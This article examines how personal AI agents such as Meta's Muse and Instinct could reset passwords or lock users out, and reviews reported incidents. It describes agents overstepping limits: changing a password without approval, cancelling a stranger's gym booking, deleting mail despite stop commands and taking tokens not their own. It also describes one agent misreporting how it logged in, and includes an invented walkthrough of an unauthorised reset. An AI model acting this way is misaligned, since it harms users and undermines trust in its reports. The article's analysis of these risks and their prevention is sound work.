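# Password resets and account lockouts caused by personal AI agents, and how to prevent them

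## How account recovery works and how a personal agent gets access

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person in that person's accounts, apps and browser. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a flight, it can open the airline's site, fill in the traveller's details and pay. To do this it needs access to the user's accounts, and that access can also let it reach the pages and messages used to change passwords and recover accounts. The agent may then change a credential that the user never meant it to touch. A credential is anything that proves the right to enter an account, such as a password, a passkey, an access token or a one-time code. The agent's activity may also cause a lockout, in which the rightful user cannot enter the account by the usual means. Both outcomes involve login and recovery procedures that are much older than AI agents.

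### Muse and Instinct

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and later opened it to adults in the UK. Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) compares the exchange to a text thread. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a software-emulated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Muse can reach email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Nicole Nguyen of the Wall Street Journal, whose week-long test Mint republished, cites more than 3.4 million downloads.

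Instinct is a personal agent from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco start-up founded by Noah Shinn. In November 2026 it was still a free, invitation-only beta, according to OKDIARIO's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*. Users text or call it through iMessage, SMS or WhatsApp, and use a website or Mac app only to connect accounts and change settings. Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* relays an estimate of more than 100,000 users by mid-September and adds that the agent has its own computer and phone number. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* notes that the agent can also use services that have no API (an interface for other programs), because its developers trained the model to operate a phone and a computer as a person would. In September the company added an email address for each agent, support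 for authenticator apps and a telephone service, according to Kurir's *Najveći neprijatelj Marka Zakerberga ima 23 godine*.

Most of these details originate with the two companies, in launch statements, websites and legal terms. They describe how the products should work.

### Four ways into an account

A connector is a link between the agent and a service, and it usually works through an access token instead of the user's password. The user picks the service in the agent's settings, and the service shows its own login page with a list of the requested permissions. Once the user agrees, the service issues a token to the agent's software. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the service checks each request against the token's scope, the list of operations that the token permits. Nguyen gave Muse read-only access to her Gmail account, so it could see messages but not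 delete or send them. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* reports that Muse can also connect to services missing from Meta's list if they have a public API, though the user sometimes has to complete some steps manually. Instinct's link to Google Workspace covers the calendar, the Gmail inbox and metadata about files and messages, according to OKDIARIO.

Scope limits what the agent can do inside the connected service. It does not limit what the messages found there can unlock elsewhere. A token for reading mail cannot change the password of the mail account itself. But when a shop sends a reset link, the secret is in the text of the message, and anything that can read the text and operate a browser can open the link. This is an inference from how reset links work, and it holds for read-only access as much as for full access. (Meta states that Muse ignores reset links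 and one-time codes in connected mail.)

With a stored password, the agent logs in as the user would. Muse has what Meta calls a Secure Credentials Store, which fills in the login without showing the password to the AI model. Software that does this is called a credential broker. Instinct keeps passwords in its Vault. A password has no scope to limit the agent's access, so the service it logs in to records a normal login and offers every page the user would get, including the security settings.

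An agent can also work in a browser session that is already open. After a login, the service gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, and the browser returns it with each request so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. Nguyen logged in to a childcare-booking site by hand in Muse's browser, and the agent then made the reservations. The agent does not need a password for this, yet it can open most of what the user can open, except pages where the provider requires re-authentication (a fresh proof of identity before a sensitive change). Zeeb (2026) reports in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* that Instinct's cloud computer keeps cached credentials between tasks. Zeeb writes for Vellum, which sells a competing agent, though on this point he draws on Instinct's own documents and on investors' descriptions.

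A session ends when the user logs out, the token expires or the service revokes it. During internal testing of Muse, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, posted that he kept getting logged out, sometimes more than once within a few minutes, according to Khaleej Times. This was an annoyance rather than a lockout, since he could log back in.

An agent with a program on the user's phone or computer may be allowed to read notifications or see the screen, which gives it access to more than any single account. Instinct's terms, as Zeeb summarises them, provide for screen captures, cursor movements and keyboard inputs from the user's device. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives a similar list and adds audio and location. An agent that can see the screen can read a one-time code (the short-lived number that a service sends or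 an app generates to confirm a login or a change) as soon as it appears. Links to messaging accounts can also expose these codes, and Forbes BiH's *Investitori su poludjeli za ovim AI asistentom* reports that one click connects Instinct to WhatsApp, iMessage or a mail account. Libero's *L'assistente AI Instinct e i rischi strutturali per la privacy degli utenti* says that Instinct took verification codes out of incoming messages to complete sign-ups on other sites. That report is second-hand and concerns new accounts, not resets, but a reset by text message also requires reading a code in a message and typing it into a form.

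### A password reset, step by step

A password reset is for people who cannot log in, so the provider has to accept some proof other than the password. That proof is nearly always control of a recovery channel, which is the mailbox, phone number or device through which the provider lets a user regain an account. Details differ between providers, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. Someone opens the login page, chooses "forgot password" and enters a username or an email address. Many sites ask for no proof at this point. The old password goes on working, and a request that nobody follows up changes nothing.

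2. The provider generates a long random value, stores it with an expiry time and sends it to the recovery channel, either inside a reset link (a link that lets whoever opens it set a new password) or as a short code. The documentation of minimost, a small software project in which administrators issue the links, gives typical properties: a random value of 256 bits, good for one use and, by default, for 60 minutes.

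3. The recipient opens the link or types in the code. The provider's software checks that the value matches, that it has not expired and that nobody has used it before. It cannot tell from the value who opened the link.

4. The recipient chooses a new password, subject to the site's rules. GitHub's *Implementing a robust digital identity* (2022), which follows guidance from the web-security foundation OWASP, recommends longer passwords over rules about special characters. The new password replaces the old one at once, and the copy in the user's memory, phone or password manager stops working.

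5. Many providers then end the account's other sessions, in case an intruder holds one. regstack's *Security model*, the documentation of another small project, shows one way to do it: the software checks every request so that session tokens from before a password change no longer count. The user's own phone and laptop may drop out of the account along with the intruder.

The two small projects illustrate a common design but are not evidence of what any large provider does. In regstack, each token carries a stated purpose, and the software rejects a session token where it expects a reset token. An open session therefore does not give an agent a reset token. The agent can still try to change the password on the account's settings page, where providers often ask for the current password first, or it can start a reset and fetch the message from the recovery channel. The reset requires neither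 the current password nor an open session.

### Second factors, passkeys and recovery addresses

A second factor is proof of identity that the provider requires in addition to the password, so that a stolen password alone does not open the account. Common forms are a code by text message, a prompt on a phone the provider already knows, a hardware key and a code from an authenticator app. The app and the provider share a secret, and each computes the code from that secret and the current time without exchanging messages. The code is typically a six-digit number that changes every 30 seconds. Any device with a copy of the secret can produce the same codes as the user's phone. If Instinct's support for authenticators works this way, which is unclear from Kurir's short description, the agent can supply the second factor by itself.

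Some providers require the second factor for a password reset and others don't. Both the reset code and the login code are often sent by text message. If they go to the same phone number, access to its messages is enough to reset the password and pass the second-factor check.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The provider keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. At login the provider sends a random challenge. After the user gives a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, the device signs the challenge with the private key, and the provider verifies the signature with the public key. Auth0's *login security* compares the experience to unlocking a phone. There is no code for an agent to find in a mailbox. Because devices get lost, *best practices*, from the small login project Ave, advises users to sync their passkeys and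 to register several on different devices. Many providers also keep a reset by email as a fallback, which lets anyone who controls the mailbox get into the account, however strong the passkey is.

A recovery address is the email address to which a provider sends reset messages. In most cases, changing it can do more lasting harm than changing the password. If an agent changes only the password of a shop account, the user still receives the reset messages and can replace the agent's password within minutes. If the agent changes only the recovery address, the old password still works, so she may not notice until she forgets it, perhaps months later, and the reset link goes to a mailbox she cannot open. In the meantime, anyone with access to that mailbox can reset the password repeatedly, even if she chooses a new one. Some providers alert the old address or let it be used for recovery for a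 while, which shortens the harm if the user notices in time.

This can happen without an attacker. Many shopping sites use the contact address for account recovery, so an agent that changes the email to receive delivery notices also changes the recovery address. If the agent has its own mailbox, as Instinct's now do, it might enter that address, and the user would then depend on a mailbox at a start-up in beta to recover the shop account. This case is hypothetical and based on the product's reported features. Changing the recovery phone number has the same effect. Adding a passkey can have a similar effect, because the passkey still opens the account after the user sets a new password, unless the provider removes it.

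### One user and five accounts

How many accounts a single reset can affect depends on which accounts are used to recover others. Joan Pell, an invented user, has accounts with an email provider, a bank, a phone carrier, a shop and a social network. She logs in to her email with a password and a texted code. Her bank also uses texted codes, and the other three accounts have only a password.

| Joan's account | What a reset requires | What control of the account opens |
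|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | A code texted to her mobile number | Reset links for the carrier, the shop and the social account, and half of what a bank reset requires |
| Phone carrier | A link sent to her mailbox | Her mobile number, if the carrier agrees to move it to another SIM card |
| Bank | A link sent to her mailbox and a code texted to her number | Her money, but no other account |
| Shop | A link sent to her mailbox | A saved payment card, but no other account |
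| Social account | A link sent to her mailbox or a code texted to her number | Her private messages, and any service where she logs in with this account |

Joan's mailbox and mobile number can be used to recover her other accounts. Someone who can read the mailbox can reset the shop, social and carrier accounts. The carrier account may then let them take over the number, which is the last thing they need to get into the bank account. Someone who starts with the number needs fewer steps. They can reset the mailbox password with one text, pass the login check with a second, and then use the mailbox to get into everything else. The shop account gives no access to the others. Joan can use either the mailbox or the carrier account to recover the other, but not if she loses both.

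Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity-security company Descope, warns in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that an agent with access to someone's email could reset the passwords of their banking, shopping and other personal accounts. He cites no case of this happening. The warning applies to Joan's shop account, but resetting her bank password takes more than access to her mailbox.

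Joan now starts using a personal agent. She gives it read-only access to her mailbox, saves her shop password in its password store, and logs in to the carrier's site in its browser so that it can look into a bill. She also installs its program on her laptop, where her text messages appear too, and allows it to read the screen. Although none of these four permissions is labeled as allowing password resets, together they give the agent access to both of her recovery channels. Unless a filter, approval step or provider check stops it, the agent is technically able to reset all five accounts, including her bank and mailbox.

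The agent is also a sixth account, with its own login. If Joan's agent is Muse and her social account is Facebook, whoever takes over the Facebook account also gets everything she has shared with Muse, as Nguyen points out. In the table, the social account gives access to almost no other accounts, but in this case it would give access to the mailbox through the agent.

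## What counts as an unauthorised reset, and what has been reported

Joan gave her agent four permissions that together let it get into every account she has, but she did not thereby agree to a reset. An unauthorised change is a credential change that the user neither asked for nor approved, even if the user had given the agent access to the account. Credential changes are changes to passwords, passkeys, second factors, recovery addresses and recovery phone numbers. An unauthorised reset is an unauthorised change that the agent makes through the recovery procedure, with a reset link or a code. If the agent instead logs in and replaces the password on the settings page without the user's request or approval, that is an unauthorised change but not a reset.

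A reset is unauthorised if the account's owner did not approve it beforehand, whether or not it causes harm. If the agent resets Joan's shop password without her agreement and sends her the new one, the reset is unauthorised even though she has lost almost nothing. This is true whether the agent was following an attacker's hidden text or a plan of its own. It is also true if Joan says afterwards that she doesn't mind, because the agent had no permission when it acted.

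### Permission to enter and permission to act

An agent that is allowed to use an account may still not be authorised to take a particular action there. *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, an article by Kumari in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives two examples. A user who lets an agent read email has not necessarily let it send any, and a user who lets it search for hotels in a travel account has not necessarily let it book one. People usually understand the difference unaided, but Kumari argues that developers have to define it for agents through permissions and technical controls.

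Neither a token's scope nor a stored password captures this difference well, because an agent with either one may still be able to reset the password. The limits on what the agent may do then depend mainly on the user's instructions, and users rarely say that they don't want a new password.

### Five degrees of consent

A user's consent is usually a matter of degree. The table uses Joan's accounts to show five degrees of consent and what each means for a credential change.

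| Degree | What the user has done | Example | Does it permit a credential change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Asked for the act, or approved it when the agent asked | "Change my shop password and save the new one" | Yes, for that account |
| Implied by the task | Asked for something that the agent cannot do without the act | "Reorder the coffee", which requires a login to the shop | No, only the login |
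| Standing | Agreed in advance to a kind of act | "If a shop login fails, reset the password" | Yes, if the instruction mentions such changes |
| Exceeded | Agreed to less than the agent then does | Joan asks for a list of old orders, and the agent also replaces the email address on the account | No |
| Refused | Forbidden the act, or told the agent to ask first and not yet answered | "Never change anything at my bank" | No |

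The treatment of implied consent is the most open to dispute. Someone who gives a neighbour a key to water the plants has not agreed to a new lock. Logging in leaves an account unchanged, but a new password can shut out the user's other devices, and a new recovery address can cause trouble months later. These consequences justify a stricter rule for credential changes than for the ordinary steps of a task, even though the agent will sometimes stop to ask a question whose answer is obviously yes. Users who would rather avoid the interruption can give standing consent, but it should mention passwords. People who say "Do whatever it takes" are usually in a hurry and thinking of the result they want, and they probably don't mean to include changes to their recovery phone number.

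A user may explicitly consent to a change without knowing what it does. Suppose Joan tells her agent to put a new contact address on her shop account, and the shop also uses that address for account recovery. The change is authorised because she asked for it, although a careful agent would warn her about this. If she only asks to receive delivery notices and the agent replaces the address to do that, the change is unauthorised.

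The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) describes an agent exceeding its user's consent. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, was using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model work as an agent, to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move higher. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's reservation, then removed the person in first place. Bird told it to reverse this, but it could not. No credential changed, but an agent could easily make the same mistake with "Can you reset my carrier password?", treating a question about whether something is possible as a request to do it.

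Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent sort her overfull inbox after it did well on a smaller test inbox. The agent began deleting messages, although she had told it to seek confirmation before acting, according to The News International's *Meta AI breach*. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, drawing on her own post, reports that it kept going while she sent commands to stop from her phone, and that she had to run to the computer it was working on. She published screenshots of the unanswered commands. Deleting mail is not a credential change, but the case shows that telling an agent to ask first may not stop it from acting.

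### Four causes of a lockout

An unauthorised change and a lockout often occur together, but either can happen without the other. If the agent adds a passkey Joan never asked for, she can still log in as before. A lockout can also follow a change she asked for, or happen without any change. Lockouts have four main causes.

- A changed password. The user's old password stops working on every device. If the recovery channel is intact, she can usually reset the password herself within minutes.

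- A changed recovery channel or second factor. The password may still be right, but the code arrives on a phone or in an authenticator app that the user does not have. If the agent has changed only the recovery address, the lockout begins on the day she needs it. This is usually the hardest kind to undo, since the ordinary way back has gone too.

- A failed update of the password store. The provider accepts a new password, but the agent or the password manager keeps the old one, so nobody has a copy that works. This can spoil even a change that the user wanted.

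- A provider's block. The credentials are still correct, but the provider has stopped accepting them because the agent's activity looked like fraud. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reports lockouts after banks flagged agents' payments as unauthorised, though it identifies no customer and gives no number.

The user can often guess the cause from what she sees. A message that the password is wrong suggests a changed password or a failed update. A code that never arrives suggests a changed second factor, and a notice of suspicious activity suggests a block. None of these signs proves that an agent was responsible, because the user may have forgotten her password or an intruder may have changed it.

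### Hard cases

Joan tells her agent, "Get my phone bill." The carrier's site rejects the password the agent has stored. The agent requests a reset, opens the link in her mailbox, sets a new password, saves it and downloads the bill. Many people would call this good service, since Joan got what she asked for and might well have taken the same steps herself.

The reset is an unauthorised change under the definition because she asked for a bill, not a new password. The agent could not be sure she had forgotten the old one. Her phone's password manager might hold the correct password while the agent's copy was out of date, in which case the reset replaced a working password. The carrier may also log her phone out. Experimenting with her carrier account is risky because it controls the number that receives the codes for her mailbox and her bank. Fetching a bill can usually wait while the agent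 asks her a short question.

Whether the reset is unauthorised depends on the details. If Joan writes, "I've forgotten the password, sort that out and get the bill," she has effectively asked for the reset. If the agent requests the reset but waits for her reply before opening the link, no credential has changed yet. The carrier might instead accept the old password but require a new one because the old one has expired. The agent did not start this, but choosing a new password is still a credential change, and the agent should tell Joan before doing so.

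Business Insider reported that Mehdi Jamei asked the agent Instinct to cancel two event bookings. It took a login code from his Gmail without asking him, and afterwards gave him a false account of how it had logged in. The agent used a credential but did not change one, so this case is not evidence of an unauthorised reset or a lockout.

It is harder to say how far Jamei had consented. He asked for the cancellations, which implied consent to a login if the site required one. Fetching the one-time code seems to have gone beyond that consent, although it is arguable that his request implied this too. A site sends the code so that the account holder can confirm that the login is his, and he had not agreed to let the agent remove that confirmation by fetching the code itself. A reset that relies on a mailed code takes much the same steps, so this one login suggests that Instinct could also have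 carried out such a reset, unless a control specific to resets would have stopped it.

A user who finds his password changed will probably ask the agent what happened, and the answer may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of AI agents over three weeks in February 2026, describes several cases in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system did not match the report. The provider's security notices and the account's login history are better evidence than the agent's explanation, although they may not show whether the agent or the user made the change.

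The Rank Math dispute is about a credential that a company's software added without a clear request. Rank Math is a plugin for WordPress, the software behind many websites. More than 4 million sites use it to help them appear in search results. In late August 2026 Sybre Waaijer, who develops a competing plugin, reported that version 1.0.277 created a WordPress Application Password when an administrator with a connected Rank Math account opened the "Help & Support" page. This extra password lets a program act as that user. He said the plugin then sent it to servers of the parent company, group.one, for use by an AI support agent. A terms-and-conditions box did appear, but according to Waaijer's account in Search Engine Journal's *Rank Math WordPress Plugin Accused Of Secretly Taking Admin Access*, the transfer had already begun.

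Under WordPress's procedure for such passwords, a program identifies itself on an approval screen and receives the password only after the user agrees. Rank Math's version, as Waaijer described it, skipped this step. The password had the administrator's own level of access, never expired and outlasted the support page. The owner had to find it in the user profile and revoke it by hand. Fernandez (2026), in *Rank Math is accused of creating an admin level WordPress Application Password*, points out that an administrator can install plugins, add users and edit any page. He also cautioned on 31 August that the company had not yet answered and that nobody had confirmed a breach.

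Rank Math then acknowledged that its consent process had not been explicit. It paused the support agent and promised to bring it back with a plain-language request for consent before any password is created. Search Engine Journal reports that the company also defended its handling of the passwords, saying that it encrypted them and did not keep them, that the agent gained no more privileges than the user had, and that the agent could only read the site. These points concern what the company did with its access, not whether the owner had agreed to the new password, and on consent the company largely conceded the complaint. If Waaijer was right that the password gave administrator access and Rank Math was right that the agent could only read, the read-only limit was in the agent's software and would not have restricted anyone else who obtained the password.

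This counts as a credential change because an extra password, like an extra passkey, adds a way into the account. The owner did not ask for it or clearly approve it. A terms box is weak approval for a specific change the user does not know about, even if it appears before the change. But the case should not be counted as a reset by a personal agent because, according to Waaijer, ordinary plugin code created the password for a vendor's agent. The owner's own password still worked, so there was no lockout.

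### The Hatch report

One published report describes a personal agent changing its own user's password. In the summer of 2026, Meta employees were testing a consumer agent, internally codenamed Hatch, that could shop, book restaurants and manage inboxes. In August, one of them complained that Hatch had gone into Gmail and then changed the password on a health-tracking account without the employee's approval. *Inside Meta's Efforts*, an article in The Information on the company's attempts to make the agent safe before release, first reported the complaint, and Kumari summarises it.

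If the employee's account is accurate, the case meets the definition, because the agent was acting for the employee and a password changed without the employee's agreement. The mention of Gmail suggests a reset link or a mailed code, since a health site would probably send one there, but Kumari does not describe the mechanism. She also does not say what task Hatch was working on, what its exact instructions were, or whether the employee could still get into the account. The employee may have had the new password at once or may have needed another reset, so it would be wrong to count this as a lockout.

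The evidence is one unnamed employee's complaint, which a news organisation reported. Kumari's article includes no comment from Meta on the incident. Testers also reported that Hatch sent an email without permission, moved Chase Travel points into a hospitality account and revealed a password stored in a dedicated Gmail account, which makes the complaint somewhat more plausible. Meta reportedly built what it called a "hard gate", which makes the agent pause for approval before certain sensitive actions, and a separate vault for reset links and two-factor codes. Meta could have taken these precautions without any incident, so they do not confirm the complaint.

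It is also unclear how far the report applies to the product people use now. Hatch was probably an earlier version of Muse, since the two have similar functions and Meta released Muse on the day Kumari's article appeared, though Kumari does not connect them. Employees were testing unfinished software, and Meta says the released Muse ignores reset links and codes in connected mail. Staff have continued to complain since the launch. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Her complaint was about privacy and involved no change to a credential.

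### Incident databases and an expert's claim

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists two incidents involving the agent Instinct, both dated 21 August 2026. In one, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the agent had sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her, and she disconnected her mail. Spear Street Technology later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. In the other, Claire Vo, founder of an AI product company, reported that Instinct summarised her emails three hours after she had disconnected it from Google. Neither entry describes a credential change.

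The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. Its entry *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* covers the same complaints and classes them as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because no actual harm had been documented. It also states that the agent kept accessing inboxes after users revoked access. According to the more careful entry in the AI Incident Database, Instinct had kept copies of Vo's mail, the last of which reportedly dated from before the disconnection, and nobody had confirmed continued access to her account. The AI Incident Database entry deserves more weight here because it is more detailed and because an AI system generated the OECD's text, as the OECD page discloses. Another entry in the OECD monitor, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data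 Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), concerns deleted emails and malicious add-ons.

Bhargava told Tom's Guide that an agent with access to someone's email could reset that person's other passwords. In the same interview, he listed password resets among the things people in his field are already seeing agents do, but he identified no user, product or date. He had tried Muse by then, so he was speaking after the Hatch report came out and may have been referring to it. If so, his statement does not add a second case. He also has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells identity security. He may know of customer incidents that he cannot discuss, but readers cannot check that from the interview.

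The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* describes a much better-known series of resets, in which attackers had Meta's support assistant add their own email addresses to other people's accounts and reset the passwords. The owners had not agreed to these changes, but the assistant was Meta's system, not the owners' personal agent.

### How many cases there are

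There is no publicly verified case of a personal agent resetting its own user's password without consent, or of such a reset locking the user out. There is one report of an unauthorised password change, the Hatch case. To verify such a case, someone would first have to show that the password changed, which the provider's notice and the time of the change could establish. They would also need a log of the agent's actions that matches that time to show that the agent made the change, because the user may have changed the password and forgotten, or an intruder may have changed it. The full conversation and the agent's saved instructions would show whether the user had asked for or approved the change. A claim of lockout also needs evidence that the user tried the usual ways of getting into the account and failed.

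The reports differ widely in how close they come to this.

| Report | Did the user's own agent change a credential? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch and the health-tracking account | Reportedly yes, a password | One unnamed employee's complaint, through the press |
| Jamei's event bookings | No, it used a login code | A named user's case, through Business Insider |
| Rank Math's support agent | No, a vendor's plugin added a password | A named developer's description of the code, and the company's admission about consent |
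| Stanton's and Vo's mail | No | Two named users' own reports |
| Yue's inbox | No | A named user's own report, with screenshots |
| Bird's gym class | No | A named user's own blog post |
| Bhargava's statement | He says that agents do this | An expert's claim without a case |
| Lockouts after agents' payments | No, banks blocked the accounts | A press report without named customers |

The best-documented failures are unwanted emails, deletions and bookings. The one direct report of a password change, the Hatch report, is among the weaker ones. The reports about Stanton, Bird and Yue make it easier to believe because they show agents going beyond what users had agreed to, but they don't show how often such agents change passwords.

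There could have been more than one case. A user who finds that her shop password no longer works will probably assume that she forgot it and reset it. The provider may have recorded only a normal login and a normal reset, and the companies that run the agents do not have to publish their support tickets. But reporters have followed Muse and Instinct closely since the summer, and testers have been quick to complain in public about much smaller things, such as a single harmless email. If these agents were often locking people out of their mail or bank accounts, some named users would probably have come forward by now. The lack of such reports is a reason to doubt that serious lockouts are common among current users, but it is weak evidence about unreported resets of minor accounts. Nguyen's figure of more than 3.4 million downloads for Muse does not help to estimate a rate, because it does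 not show how many people connected a mailbox or how often the agent met a login it could not pass.

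## Why an agent resets a password to finish another task

An agent can reset a password simply because a login failed during another task, with no attacker or software fault involved. Its training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than respecting limits the user never stated. In other cases, its software may have dropped an instruction to ask first, or the agent may have misunderstood what the user wants or what a page means. Researchers have tested each of these causes, mostly on coding and desktop agents in simulated settings. None of the experiments described here measured password resets by a consumer product.

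### A failed login, step by step

Joan asks her agent to reorder coffee from her usual shop. The agent has saved her password for the shop, but it is out of date because she changed it from her phone last week. The example run below is invented, and some products may block parts of it.

An agent works in a loop. Its software gives the AI model a context, which is everything the model has to work from: the user's request, any standing instructions, the steps so far and the current page. The model produces the next action, such as a click. The software carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

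1. *The task.* The context contains "Reorder the coffee" and nothing about passwords. The agent opens the shop's site, and its credential broker fills in the login.

2. *The failed login.* The shop shows "Incorrect email or password" beside a "forgot password" link. The message would be the same if Joan had saved the password with a typing error or used a different email address for this shop.

3. *The choice.* The agent can ask Joan, try again or click the link. A question may leave the order waiting for hours. The old password will fail again, and repeated attempts may cause the shop to block the account. The link is already on the page and leads back to the order.

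4. *The code.* The agent clicks the link, and the shop sends a six-digit code to Joan's mailbox. The agent searches her mail for the newest message from the shop and copies the code, much as Instinct reportedly did with Jamei's login code. Muse should get no further than this if it ignores such codes, as Meta says it does.

5. *The new password.* The agent enters the code, generates a password that meets the shop's rules and saves it in its own store. The password on Joan's phone no longer works.

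6. *The order.* The agent logs in, buys the coffee and tells Joan that it is on its way. It may or may not mention the reset.

The password does not change until the fifth step, so the agent could still stop and ask the user after finding the code. But by then its context contains a half-finished reset, and the most obvious next action is to finish it.

### Why the reset scores higher

Developers often train agents by letting them attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. As an invented example, suppose that a finished task scores 1, an unfinished task scores 0, and nothing else counts. Joan answers a question in time in 70% of cases, so asking scores 0.70 on average. Retrying the outdated password scores 0. Resetting it works in 95% of cases and scores 0.95 on average, which is 0.25 more than asking.

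The developer now subtracts a penalty *c* whenever the agent changes a credential without approval. The reset then scores 0.95 − *c*, and asking does better once *c* is more than 0.25. A penalty worth a quarter of a finished task is therefore enough, provided that the scoring catches every such change. If it catches only a fraction *d* of them, the average penalty shrinks to *d* × *c*. With *a* as the chance that asking gets the task done, asking does better when

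*c* > (0.95 − *a*) / *d*

The table gives the penalty that *c* must exceed, measured in finished tasks.

| Chance that asking finishes the task | Scoring catches every change | It catches one in five | It catches one in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 2.75 | 11 |
| 0%, because nobody answers | 0.95 | 4.75 | 19 |

Scoring can easily miss the password reset because the coffee order succeeds and Joan's phone doesn't fail to log in until the next day. An hour spent recovering her account would matter more to her than one coffee order, but a score based only on the order doesn't include that hour.

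The bottom row also fits automated tests. In OSWorld, a widely used simulated desktop for testing agents, the agent receives an instruction and acts until it declares success or failure or runs out of steps (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025, *Just Do It!?*). No user is there to reply, so asking a question cannot help the agent finish.

Real training is more complicated than this calculation. Companies may also reward good questions or train on examples of restraint, and they publish little about their scoring. An agent also doesn't do this calculation at the login page. The calculation shows only which way a completion score pushes an agent, and how quickly the necessary penalty grows when the scoring doesn't count the side effect.

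### Limits the user never stated

The gym waitlist case, in which Andrew Bird's OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's reservation during ordinary use, became public in August 2026. The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agent had already used a flaw in the gym's booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit.

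The booking system's API did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the agent's message to Bird, in which the agent presented the cancellation as a test and told him he had moved up to third.

The agent tested whether a cancellation was possible by making one, and this caused the damage. To test a password reset the same way, an agent would have to set a new password.

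In a notice on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The directorate advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Its notice relies on ABC News' report and does not independently confirm the facts. Anthropic and the developer of the booking software had not responded to requests for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). Bird has deleted his blog post without giving a reason and told the BBC that he was unavailable for an interview. The case therefore rests on one user's version of events. In the deleted post, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*, Bird described the agent as helpful rather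 than malicious.

A user could try to state the missing limits in advance. In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was harmless*, Graham Barlow writes that he now adds a sentence to his requests, in which he tells the agent to use only the normal options open to an ordinary user, to leave other people's bookings and accounts alone, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Barlow admits that one sentence will not solve the problem. People write such rules in response to the last accident, and this one would have ruled out the cancellation at the gym, but it might not prevent a password reset. "Forgot password" is a normal option for an ordinary user, the account is Joan's own, and an agent could reasonably treat a new password as reversible.

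Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how much a stated limit helps. They gave coding agents harmless tasks that could be completed without overstepping, but made tempting, unauthorised actions available too. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a messy folder. The folder contains some obvious rubbish and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of a database password and an access key. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything in the folder, including that file.

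For 76 of these scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of the request, identical except that one included a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran both in Claude Code with three different models. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs in which the agent overstepped from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spelling out the limits seems to help, but the researchers chose these scenarios by hand and warn that the effect is probably smaller elsewhere. When they varied four other features of the tasks at the same time, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

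In their larger test of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which is built to ask before it continues. OpenHands finished 74.8% of tasks, against 69.9% for Claude Code, so asking did not obviously reduce the work it completed. The comparison slightly favors OpenHands because the researchers left out its runs that timed out. They also switched off permission checks, so the figures do not describe Claude Code as a cautious user would run it.

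Agents have also used credentials that nobody gave them, which is closer to Joan's failed login than deleted files are. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, describes rare cases of unauthorised emails sent to complete tasks. It also mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. The American Bazaar adds that the model used a GitHub access token that was not its own. (GitHub is a service on which programmers store and share code.)

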